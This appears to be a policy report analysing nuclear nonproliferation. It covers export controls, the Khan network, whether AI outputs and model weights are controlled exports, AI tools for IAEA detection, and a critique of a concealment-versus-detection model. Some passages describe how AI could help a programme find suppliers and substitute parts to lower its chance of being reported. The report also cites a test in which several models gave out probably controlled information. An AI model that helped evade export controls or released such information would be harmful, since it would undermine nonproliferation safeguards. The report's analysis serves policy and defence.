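As of 7 December, the IAEA still had no inspectors in Iran and the country's Supreme Leader had still not authorised talks, according to Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)). Eslami also said that Iranian expertise would be enough to rebuild the damaged installations.

### Information, access and political will

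Before a secret programme comes to light, inspectors mostly lack information. They did not know which buildings to ask about in Iraq, or that Libya was buying centrifuges. Better analysis of open sources might have helped somewhat in both countries, although the decisive clues came from people and intercepted goods. Inspectors in Iraq also lacked access, so even if they had suspected the right building at Tuwaitha, they would have had trouble getting into it.

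Getting access after a discovery has usually been harder than making the discovery. North Korea never let inspectors into the two sites they wanted to see, and Syria took 17 years to allow a proper excavation of the ruin they wanted to dig up. In Iran, the agency can state the amount of missing uranium to a tenth of a kilogram but cannot check whether it is still there. More satellite images or a better search of public documents would narrow down the possibilities, but a few days of inspection in the tunnels at Isfahan would probably confirm or rule out most of them.

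Access in turn depends on political will, first of all in the state itself. Libya opened up because its leader had decided to give up the programme, Syria because a new government wanted to clear up what its predecessor had hidden, and South Korea because it had accepted new reporting duties. Outside pressure helped in Libya and Syria. The IAEA's Board found North Korea, Syria and Iran in breach and reported them to the Security Council, but where a government was determined to refuse access, that alone did not open any closed site. Bombing, the alternative used in Syria and Iran, destroyed the Syrian reactor but left its fuel unaccounted for. In Iran it wrecked the known enrichment plants and ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium.

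## Export controls on dual-use equipment and knowledge

Inspectors and satellites find most of their evidence after a state has started to build. Export controls apply earlier, while the state is still collecting equipment and knowledge. They require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad or shares certain know-how with foreigners. Refusing a licence may delay a weapons programme, and the attempt to buy may reveal that the programme exists.

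### The suppliers' rules

The NPT forbids its members to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make or process it, unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not define that phrase, so 15 supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covers. Their list is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. The group, now known as the Zangger Committee, has 39 members, and its decisions bind a member only once that member writes them into national law, according to the committee's own account in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

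In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers began meeting in London the next year, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has 48 members. Its trigger list is much like the Zangger Committee's, but the NSG also controls technology, such as reactor designs, and dual-use goods. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule on exports covers neither, as an Argentine diplomat told the treaty's 2026 review conference on the group's behalf (Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*).

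The Nuclear Suppliers Group added its dual-use list in 1992, after Iraq bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to make equipment on the trigger list. The dual-use list covers both fissile material production and weaponization, according to the group's own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The list includes only goods that are "significant" and "controllable", which leaves much of what a programme needs off both lists.

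Also in 1992, the members agreed to sell trigger-list goods only to non-nuclear-weapon states whose nuclear activities are all under safeguards. In 2008 they made an exception for India, whose test had led to the group's creation. India had promised to separate its civil and military plants and to continue its moratorium on testing. Critics objected that the exception rewarded a country that had stayed outside the treaty.

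The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list cannot cover everything that might be useful, and it changes slowly. Members agree on amendments by consensus once a year, and the IAEA publishes the consolidated lists every three years (Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026)). In 2004 the group therefore adopted a catch-all rule, which lets a government require a licence for unlisted goods that are or may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme, but the rule works only if somebody already suspects the buyer.

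The committee and the group are both voluntary. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, also from 2004, obliges every state to control exports of weapons-related materials, mainly to keep them from terrorists and smugglers. But the resolution does not list the goods to be controlled, and a country can pass the required law without the officials to enforce it.

### One application

Suppose an engineering company in an NSG country receives an order for a machine on the dual-use list. The customer, in a country without nuclear weapons, says it makes pumps. The company looks up the machine on its national control list, checks that the customer exists, and asks the customer to sign a statement of where the machine will be and what it will be used for. The company then applies for a licence.

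Exporters apply to a national authority for a licence, because the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) do not decide together on individual sales. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles nuclear equipment and material, and the Energy Department handles nuclear technology. The authority usually consults other ministries and the intelligence services. They ask whether a buyer of that type and size needs the equipment, who owns the buyer, and whether anyone has refused to supply the buyer before. For trigger-list goods, the UK government requires exporters to cite earlier applications for the same items and customer, and to describe any larger project the export belongs to.

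If officials find that another NSG member refused a sale to the same factory last year, they must consult that government before they approve this one. They may then refuse the licence or grant it on conditions, such as a ban on resale and a visit by embassy staff after delivery. A visit can confirm only where the machine is on that day, and the machine may work for another twenty years.

If the factory had ordered a simpler, unlisted machine, the company would normally have needed no licence. The catch-all rule would have required one if the government had warned the company about the factory or, in many countries, if the company had known of a link to a weapons programme.

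Most export applications succeed. The group says its members have refused listed goods to few NPT members, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, but it gives no figures. Some developing countries have complained for decades that suppliers use the lists to keep them from technology they were promised under the treaty. The group denies this, but outsiders cannot check because it keeps its discussions confidential.

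### What a refusal reveals

A government that refuses a dual-use sale notifies the other members, who must then consult it before selling the same thing to the same buyer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this a no-undercut policy, because it stops companies in one country from profiting from a sale that another country refused. The 47 other governments also learn from the notification what the buyer tried to purchase. If several of them have had similar enquiries, together they can recognise a programme that none could have identified from its own records.

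Many suspicious enquiries never become export licence applications. If a sales manager ignores an odd request, nobody else hears of it, so several governments ask companies to report such requests. In 2004 the IAEA, which is not a member of the NSG, set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. The agency asks states to share these reports voluntarily so that it can check them against what the buyer's state has declared.

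This information has gaps, and a strange order may come from an honest firm with an unusual product. Still, a programme that buys abroad has to hide its purpose from many people. If it places 50 revealing orders and each has a 3 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being noticed and reported, the chance that at least one is reported is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 per cent. With 25 orders, it is 53 per cent. This calculation treats the orders as independent, but in reality a single informer can expose all of them at once, which is roughly what happened to A. Q. Khan.

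### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Khan worked as a metallurgist for a Dutch company that took part in a European centrifuge project. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with copied designs, knowing which firms made the parts. Pakistan then bought from many of those firms. Export lists at the time covered complete enrichment equipment better than its components, and some governments were slow to act on warnings. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so it could keep watching him.

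Khan later used this purchasing operation to sell to other countries. His network supplied Iran from 1987, North Korea during the 1990s and Libya from 1997. It also offered help to Iraq in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. The network bought or made parts in several countries and sent many of them through Dubai. A factory in Malaysia produced thousands of centrifuge components, and its managers said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Malaysia belonged to the NSG, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010.

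American and British intelligence services had followed the trade for several years before they stopped the shipment to Libya in 2003. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and the president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let the IAEA question him in person. The catch-all rule and Resolution 1540 came within four months of his confession.

The network sold to several states over 16 years, so export controls clearly failed to deny them equipment. Licensing officers did not expose the network either. Spies could penetrate it, but only because its customers had to import so much. It is harder to say how much the customers gained, because most of them bought a poor centrifuge.

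### Whether controls slow programmes down

We cannot observe what would have happened without export controls, so the evidence for their effect comes from cases in which suppliers cut a state off. In 1978 France, under American pressure, backed out of building a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. Pakistan did not start up a reactor to make plutonium for weapons until 1998. France's withdrawal probably helped to delay the plutonium route by many years, but it did not stop Pakistan from building a bomb, because Pakistan had already begun work on uranium enrichment.

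After India's 1974 test, Canada stopped helping with a half-built power reactor in Rajasthan. India finished it alone, years late, then built a series of reactors to its own designs and kept many of them outside safeguards. The main argument against strict controls is that they push a state to make its own equipment, and suppliers can then no longer influence the state or see what it is buying. North Korea's move to making centrifuge parts at home also supports this argument.

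Figures from comparisons of many programmes, such as Hymans's, cannot separate the effect of export controls from that of bad management. Kemp doubts that controls still stop anyone from building a simple centrifuge.

Refusing an export can delay a programme by years and still leave the country better able to supply itself twenty years later. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on what happens in the meantime. Libya gave up its weapons programme, but Pakistan did not. Nobody seems to have measured the delay well, but it is likely to be longest where industry is weakest, because a country that cannot make a replacement part has to buy it.

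### What AI and 3D printing change

The material Khan brought home from the Netherlands included something close to a list of suppliers. An AI system can now assemble much of this kind of information from company websites, trade directories and technical papers in any language. It can also suggest whether an ordinary product might replace a controlled one. AI makes it easier to find suppliers and substitutes because both tasks depend on gathering information.

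AI can help with the paperwork for the later steps in acquiring equipment, but someone still has to pay, a company has to agree to sell, a carrier has to move the goods across borders, and engineers have to install the machine and get it working. A substitute that looks right on paper may also fail in the plant months later. Because AI can help with paperwork, a polished application is even weaker evidence of an honest buyer than it was before, so licensing officers have more reason to check facts outside the documents. They can also use AI to search trade data.

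A good substitute affects the chance of detection more than it affects the cost. In the example with 50 orders, an AI system that let the programme make or replace half the parts at home would cut the chance of a report from 78 to 53 per cent. This is the most plausible way gathering open information could weaken export controls, but it works only if the country has workshops that can act on the advice.

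3D printing, also called additive manufacturing, builds a part in layers from a digital file. If a state printed its parts instead of importing them, as Allison and Herzog fear, border officers would have no parts to intercept. Governments would instead have to control the printer, the raw material and the digital file, which can be emailed across borders.

Montgomery's doubts about how well states absorb new technology apply here too. Printed metal often needs further machining and testing before it is fit for demanding work, and users need experience to know which parts to reject. The best printers are expensive industrial machines that governments can license. If Kemp is right that a state can already make a simple centrifuge with ordinary machine tools, a printer adds little. It would matter more to a state that wants difficult parts and has money but few skilled machinists.

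No state is publicly known to have obtained fissile material through 3D printing. The effect of combining 3D printing with AI is harder to judge than the effect of either alone, because an AI system that could correct a printer's faults as they occur would supply some of the experience a state lacks.

### Controls on knowledge

Lawyers call the sharing of know-how without a physical object an intangible transfer. It can happen in an email, a lecture or a conversation at a conference, none of which passes through customs. The main American rule for nuclear know-how is Part 810 of the federal regulations. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who shares technology or gives assistance for enrichment, reprocessing, reactors and most other steps in making nuclear fuel.

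Under Part 810, sharing technology inside the United States can count as an export, as when an engineer in Ohio explains controlled reactor technology to a Chinese colleague. Companies may export most reactor technology to a list of approved countries without individual permission, but they must report it. Exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology always need specific permission from the Secretary of Energy, even to a close ally. In June 2026 the department added Thailand to the approved list as part of an effort to promote nuclear exports (Department of Energy).

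Part 810 exempts public information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish. Without this exemption, a university could hardly teach nuclear engineering. A company asked the Department of Energy whether it could give a foreign customer seminars based on published documents. The department said it could, but that an "interpretation or analysis of publicly available information" that is not itself public may still need permission, a limit that bears directly on information aggregation.

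The principle resembles classification by compilation. It also means that an analysis published on an open website is exempt, while the same analysis sent privately to one foreign client may not be. The department wrote its answers with consultants in mind, and they do not mention AI. The newest dated answers are from 2019, and none of them are binding, because only the department's general counsel can bind it.

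### Whether an AI system's answer is an export

Suppose an engineer abroad asks an American company's AI model to compare published reports on nuclear fuel technology. The reports are all public, but the model's analysis is new, and only the engineer sees it. This case is close to the seminar question, except that the consultant is an AI model.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that AI answers can be controlled exports under the two main sets of American rules for other technology, one for military goods and one for dual-use goods. Both define controlled information by what it is useful for, regardless of who wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, whose work the article draws on, tested models from four American developers with the help of a specialist in the military rules. Every model, when asked plain questions without tricks, produced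 information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and the institute has not named the categories, so the test provides little evidence about nuclear technology in particular.

The dual-use rules define the exporter as whoever in the United States can decide and control what is sent. Just Security concludes that this is normally the company that runs the model, since the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked its model. The exemption for published information may not apply, because the model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained, and a private answer to one person is not a publication.

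Older guidance supports the opposite view. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of technology that a customer creates with it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An AI company might argue that it, too, only supplies a tool. The comparison works well for a customer who runs their own software on rented computers, but less well for a chatbot, because the company's model supplies the technical content. Just Security probably has the better reading, but when it published the article, neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department, which runs the military export rules, had issued authoritative guidance.

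The "born classified" rule might also apply if a model described a nuclear weapon design. The Atomic Energy Act defines secret weapon data without mentioning an author, so its wording could cover an AI system's text. The courts have never settled how far the rule reaches, even for human writers.

Compliance would be difficult in any case. Whether a transfer needs a licence often depends on the recipient's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. Classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, while a model answers in seconds. A company that blocked everything doubtful would make its model useless to ordinary engineers, who could turn to a foreign competitor. Just Security therefore recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive fields. Enrichment and reprocessing would be obvious candidates, since Part 810 already treats them more strictly than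 other fields.

None of this would apply to a state that runs a model on its own computers, because the only possible export would be the model itself.

### Whether a model's weights are an export

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The control was part of a larger rule on AI chips known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It did not cover models whose weights were already widely available. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also excluded closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if their training had used more than the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

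The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office decided that this announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury warned companies that the original rule remained legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the original rule on 19 November 2026, presumably including its control on weights. The new rule restricts chips instead, including by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

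These rules govern who can train and run leading AI systems. Neither the 2025 rule nor its replacement would do much to stop a weapons programme from running a published model on a modest set of computers.

To close this gap, a government would have to license the publication of weights. In the United States, it might then face the free-speech objection that *The Progressive* raised in 1979. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Licensing could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

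## Whether AI helps detection keep pace

Governments cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, but inspectors can use the same models. An AI system that translates and compares technical papers for a weapons programme can also do this for IAEA analysts looking for such a programme. Whether detection keeps pace depends on how quickly inspectors adopt these tools and whether the tools are accurate enough for a search in which almost no site is part of a weapons programme.

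### Tools in use and on trial

In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside AI specialists to Vienna for three days to advise its safeguards staff. According to the workshop summary, AI was already saving time on two tasks. It finds and ranks open-source information relevant to safeguards, so that analysts read the most promising items first. It also reviews footage from cameras in nuclear plants. Most of that footage shows nothing of interest, so software that picks out the few frames worth watching can save an inspector many hours.

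The rest of the list was suggestions. For camera footage, the specialists proposed trying multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to detect unexpected movements of nuclear material. These models can already recognise many kinds of object, so they may need few or no labelled examples from a plant. The specialists also suggested using AI to predict camera failures, which can break continuity of knowledge.

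For documents, the specialists favoured retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches the agency's own files, then writes an answer from what it finds and cites the documents so an analyst can check them. The alternative, training a model further on nuclear texts, costs more and needs repeating as the information changes. The workshop also suggested knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, institutes, papers and equipment. If a model's answer conflicts with the graph, the analyst has a reason to doubt it.

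The use of AI to analyse satellite imagery was at an earlier stage. The specialists advised the agency to build its own tests for image-analysis models, because a model that does well on ordinary pictures may do badly on the ones inspectors care about. Allison and Herzog report that combining AI with heat-sensing satellites shows early promise, but that automatic detection remains difficult because states deliberately obscure the signs.

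According to Allison and Herzog, intelligence services use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade flows, financial records and shipping data. The IAEA sees much less of this information.

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) suggests that digital twins could help inspectors prepare better questions before a visit. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant that runs alongside the real one. If the plant's output differs from what the model predicts, inspectors can ask why. This could strengthen checks at declared plants, but nobody can build a twin of a plant they do not know about.

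The workshop summary's claim that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data" is hard to defend now that models have settled open questions in physics. Its warning that language models produce plausible but wrong answers still holds, as does its main rule, that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

### What holds the tools back

A model learns to recognise something from examples, and very few secret nuclear plants are known. Those few also vary widely, from a reactor in the Syrian desert to centrifuge halls inside an Iranian mountain. Developers can generate artificial examples, as the workshop suggested, but these reflect what the developers expect a secret plant to look like, so the model may miss one that looks different.

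The shortage also makes a tool hard to test. Even if a tool correctly identified all ten of ten known plants that its developers had kept out of the training data, a lot of doubt would remain, because a tool that finds only 74 per cent of such plants would get the same score one time in twenty. Allison and Herzog note that the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes. That task is easier because there are plenty of earthquakes to train it on.

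According to the workshop summary, generative AI makes disinformation possible on an unprecedented scale, in text, images, sound and video. A state could produce disinformation itself, or a rival could frame it with fake evidence of a plant that does not exist. Analysts therefore have to spend time establishing where an image or document came from before they can use it. A tool that ranks thousands of documents by relevance may rank a good fake near the top.

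The agency also has to justify its questions to the state concerned. A state can respond when an analyst cites a building, a purchase or a scientific paper, but a neural network's score of 0.93 gives it nothing specific to answer. A government that already suspects the agency of bias could fairly complain about that. Workshop participants therefore thought smaller and older kinds of model would remain useful, because they are easier to explain and sometimes perform better on a narrow task. An AI system can also avoid the problem by pointing analysts to evidence that they then examine themselves, so that the agency never has to defend the score.

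Finally, the tools need funding and approval. The workshop listed computing equipment, staff, information security and quality checks among the agency's constraints. States give the IAEA confidential details of their plants, so it presumably cannot send these to a company's chatbot and must run models on its own computers, much as a secret weapons programme would. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms may go unused for years because of slow validation, bureaucratic inertia, and states' concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrets. By their account, detection has advanced in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme or the exposure of the Khan network.

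### Two hidden plants among 10,000 sites

Screening sites for hidden nuclear plants, like screening chatbot conversations, produces mostly false alarms because almost all the sites and conversations are innocent. Suppose analysts use an AI tool on satellite images of 10,000 industrial sites, 2 of which contain hidden plants. The tool flags 95 per cent of hidden plants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary sites.

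| | Number of sites | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden plants | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Ordinary sites | 9,998 | 1% | 100.0 |
| All sites | 10,000 | | 101.9 |

Of about 102 alarms, only about 2 are real. The tool would raise about 100 even if none of the sites contained a hidden plant, so inspectors can't tell from the number of alarms whether there is one to find.

The tool is still very useful. An alarm raises the chance that a site hides a plant from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 54. The tool reduces 10,000 sites to a list that analysts can study one by one, with a 90 per cent chance that both plants are on it.

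But inspectors could hardly visit every flagged site. The IAEA made 140 complementary access visits in one recent year, and it would have to explain to the governments of up to a hundred ordinary factories why it wanted access. It would do better to check the flagged sites against other information first. If a second tool, using trade records, had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the list would shrink to about 1.8 real plants and 1 ordinary site, which is short enough for inspectors to act on.

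A second check is less useful if it isn't independent of the first. Two tools that work from similar images will tend to misjudge the same buildings, and two reports may come from the same informant. A secret plant that made its own equipment might also leave nothing in the trade records, so checking those records could lead inspectors to rule out the site they were looking for.

The example also suggests that reducing false alarms would help more than finding a larger share of hidden plants. Raising the share of hidden plants flagged from 95 to 100 per cent would raise the expected number found by only 0.1. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would shorten the list from 102 sites to 12. Developers can measure the false-alarm rate fairly well because ordinary factories are plentiful, but they can largely only guess what share of hidden plants a tool would find. If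 analysts repeated the search every month and the tool made new mistakes each time, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms over a year.

AI could reduce this burden as well as create it. A language model can look up who owns a flagged building, read the company's filings in the local language and find a harmless explanation in minutes. This use of information aggregation may be inspectors' largest gain from AI, because ruling out innocent sites takes most of the labour.

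### Allison and Herzog's model of the race

Allison and Herzog have tried to model the race between concealment and detection numerically. They describe the model as a way to structure analysis and "not intended as a predictive tool". In it, concealment, meaning a state's ability to evade detection, starts at a score of 20, and the world's ability to detect starts at 50. The scores have no units, so only the gap between them matters.

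Concealment follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling of 120. After *t* years it stands at

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

where *g* is the growth rate. The paper uses three rates. In "Limited AI" concealment has a doubling time of three years, as 3D printing and similar technologies did. In "Disruptive AI" it is 25 months, close to the traditional pace of computer chips and equal to the interval between the release of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. In "Transformative AI" it is seven months, the pace of some AI capabilities in 2025. These are the doubling times of a curve without a ceiling, and the ceiling makes the actual growth somewhat slower.

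On current trends, detection improves in two steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. With heavy investment, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", it improves by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. These larger gains might come from AI-assisted monitoring, fleets of heat-sensing satellites or worldwide networks of particle sensors.

The gap between the scores determines the chance that outsiders detect an attempt:

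chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (concealment − detection)))

The chance of detection is close to 100 per cent when the detection score is well above the concealment score, and 55 per cent when the two are equal. When concealment is well ahead, the chance falls to 10 per cent, a floor that allows for luck and informers. Heavy investment makes the drop steeper, raising the parameter that controls it from 0.4 to 0.6.

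Allison and Herzog also assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years, based on a 0.5 per cent annual chance for each of roughly ten technically advanced states. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and adding up over ten years gives the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade. For the three growth rates, this is 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 on current trends, and 0.00, 0.13 and 0.39 with heavy investment.

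An expected 0.40 undetected attempts corresponds to a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection nearly removes the risk if concealment grows slowly, halves it at the middle rate, and barely reduces it at the fastest. In the fastest case, they would look to controls on the technology itself or to reducing states' reasons for wanting a weapon.

### What produces the six figures

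The expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years left in the decade after concealment overtakes detection. This simple rule nearly reproduces all six figures from the full equations because the chance of detection falls sharply around the point where the two scores are equal. Outsiders catch practically every attempt before that point and miss about 90 per cent after it.

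| Growth of concealment | Investment in detection | Crossover (years from start) | Simple rule | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Current trends | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | Current trends | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | Current trends | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Limited AI | Heavy | None within 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | Heavy | 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
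| Transformative AI | Heavy | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Nearly everything therefore depends on the crossover date, which follows from the starting scores, the growth rates and the size of the steps. Allison and Herzog chose all of these values, and nobody has measured them. The starting gap of 30 points reflects a common view that detection is ahead. For the middle growth rate, they count the progress from GPT-4 to o3 as one doubling and apply that rate to a state's ability to hide a centrifuge plant.

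The ceiling on concealment matters even more than its growth rate. Concealment can rise to 120, while detection ends at 59 on current trends and 82 with heavy investment, so concealment must eventually overtake detection, however slowly it grows. Even in the case with a figure of 0.00, which combines slow growth with heavy investment, detection leads by about 2 points when the decade ends, and concealment overtakes it around four months later.

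If the need for large plants and real material instead held concealment to a ceiling of 45, concealment would never overtake detection, and all six figures would be close to zero. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings only from 100 to 140. They are right to include a ceiling to represent limits on material and throughput, but they set it at about twice the level that detection reaches on current trends. They therefore assume from the start that such limits will not keep concealment below detection.

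Assuming that AI improves concealment steadily but detection only in steps may also seem unfair, because analysts use commercial AI too. If detection gained 3 points every year instead of 9 in a decade, the crossover would move from 6.3 years to about 10 with slow growth in concealment, and from 4.4 to 5.6 at the middle rate. With the fastest growth, it would barely move, from 1.1 years to 1.2. Allison and Herzog's broad conclusion about very fast growth therefore still holds under this change, provided concealment can grow that fast and that far.

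### Problems with the chance of detection

The paper's formula for the chance of detection has opposite signs in equations 2 and 5. In equation 2, and again in an appendix, detection becomes more likely as concealment outpaces it, which is the reverse of what the text describes. Equation 5 matches both the text and the published results, so the sign in equation 2 looks like a misprint.

For the present, with detection 30 points ahead, Equation 5 gives a chance above 99.99 per cent that outsiders detect a secret attempt. Allison and Herzog say they set the steepness of the curve to match a detection probability of about 90 per cent, but their formula gives 90 per cent only when detection leads by about 5 points.

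The 90 per cent figure comes from the IAEA's goals for detecting diversion of declared material. It does not apply to undeclared enrichment, because inspectors have no list of undeclared plants to sample from. It therefore does not support Allison and Herzog's inference of a 10 per cent chance of missing such enrichment. The historical record does not support near-certain detection either, since outsiders took about 20 years to notice Iran's centrifuge research.

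A lower starting chance of detection would raise the risk in the early years and make the later drop smaller. If outsiders today would find a secret programme only 70 per cent of the time, the expected number of undetected attempts per decade would be 0.15 with no AI progress, almost as high as the model's current figure for slow growth.

The 10 per cent floor, by contrast, overstates the number of undetected attempts. In the model, outsiders have one chance to detect each attempt, but a real programme runs for years and could be exposed in any of them. If the 10 per cent chance applied to each year of a seven-year programme, outsiders would detect it 52 per cent of the time, and the fastest scenario would have about 0.21 undetected attempts instead of 0.40.

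The paper is inconsistent about how much the floor matters. The main text says that raising it from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk when AI grows fastest. By the formula, the risk would fall by only about 6 per cent, because outsiders would miss 85 attempts in 100 instead of 90. The appendix is closer to the formula, as the risk changes by roughly a quarter between floors of 5 and 25 per cent. Allison and Herzog nonetheless recommend raising the floor, for example by wider environmental sampling, as one of the two most effective policies, though the floor would have to rise a lot to have that effect.

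The estimated rate of attempts also depends on the assumption that detection works. To check their figure of 0.05 attempts a year, Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes that outsiders discovered between 1991 and 2024, then exclude two that began before 1991, leaving two, or about 0.06 a year. This reflects the rate of attempts only if outsiders discovered nearly all secret programmes. If they discovered half, the true rate would be twice as high, and so would every figure in the table.

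Finally, in the model, an attempt is a danger only if nobody detects it, but detection does not always stop a state from getting nuclear weapons. North Korea still built nuclear weapons after its false declaration was discovered within months.

### If more states try

The six scenarios assume that states try equally often whatever their chances of success. Allison and Herzog also calculate a variant in which some states' success encourages others to try. In this variant, states begin to notice once concealment is about 40 points ahead of detection, and the rate of attempts can rise to four times its normal level. The increase represents two or three more states that detection had deterred.

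If growth is fastest and detection follows current trends, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76 per cent chance of at least one. Heavy investment in detection cuts the number to 0.90, so it helps more than it did when the rate of attempts was constant. At the middle growth rate, the number rises only from 0.26 to 0.36, because concealment does not gain as large a lead over detection until near the end of the decade. In the slow scenario, the number hardly changes.

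The idea behind the variant is plausible, since a government that expects to be caught has a good reason not to start. But states would act on what they believed about detection, and they might not know that it had weakened. They could also think it had weakened before it had, start a programme and be caught. The fourfold increase and the 40-point threshold are guesses, as Allison and Herzog more or less admit in calling them plausible without precedent. The variant omits alliances, regional rivals and domestic politics, which would probably influence which states tried more than detection would.

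The variant does show how much the rate of attempts matters. In the main scenarios, halving that rate halves the expected number of undetected attempts, regardless of the speed of AI or the timing of the crossover. This is the model's firmest result, though it follows from simple arithmetic. A security guarantee that removes one state's reason to want a bomb would therefore help even if all the model's guesses about technology were wrong.

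### Proposals for faster detection

Allison and Herzog want governments to improve detection now instead of waiting for the next crisis. They propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative that would bring together governments, the IAEA, the nuclear test-ban organisation and technology companies. It would offer prizes and grants for AI inspection tools, build prototypes of new sensors, and employ teams to look for new routes to a bomb so that detection could adapt before anyone used those routes. They also want groups of volunteer states to try new tools first, and the IAEA to review regularly whether to adopt techniques such as AI anomaly detection.

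Trials in volunteer states seem the most practical of these ideas. They would give developers many ordinary sites to measure false alarms on, and would let a government see how a tool reached its results before the agency used it anywhere contentious. The advice that monitoring bodies should work "more like startups than bureaucracies" is riskier, because some of the agency's slow validation protects it from making accusations based on a flawed tool. A company can correct a flawed product a month after release, but an inspectorate that wrongly accuses a country may lose its cooperation for years.

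The argument for upgrading early is sound where concealment grows fast, though the effect can be small. Allison and Herzog find that, in such cases, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. In their fastest scenario, moving the first ordinary upgrade from year 3 to year 1 would delay the crossover by less than two months. They also judge the cost of heavy investment to be modest compared with the losses it would avert, but they don't estimate either in money.

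For very fast growth, they turn to controls on AI and manufacturing, including export controls on open-weight models, watermarks in AI output and records built into manufacturing machines. These controls face the difficulties that export controls already have with published weights. A watermark would also do little against a state that runs a model on its own computers and keeps the output private.

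### The Asilomar principles

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, brought more than 100 people from universities, governments, weapons laboratories and AI companies to the Asilomar conference grounds in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, then a new technique, before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Shaw and his co-authors, who helped to organise the 2026 meeting, want similar restraint for AI to be agreed before governments and companies build it into their systems.

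*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), which the conference secretariat published in June, sets out seven principles. Several concern protecting human survival, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, global inclusion, and disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities. The others bear more directly on proliferation. Under these, AI governance should strengthen nonproliferation, and developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they lower the barriers to a weapon, and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. The fifth principle covers AI for monitoring and verification.

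Under that principle, AI should meet the standards that inspectors already have to meet. People should be able to explain its results, its data should be of known origin, and a human should be accountable for the judgement. Monitoring bodies should also protect their AI models so that nobody can use them to evade detection. Protecting the models conflicts with explaining their results. An accused state will want to examine the system that flagged it, but the same examination could show a dishonest state what the system misses. Independent experts might inspect the system on behalf of all member states as a compromise, if governments could agree on the experts.

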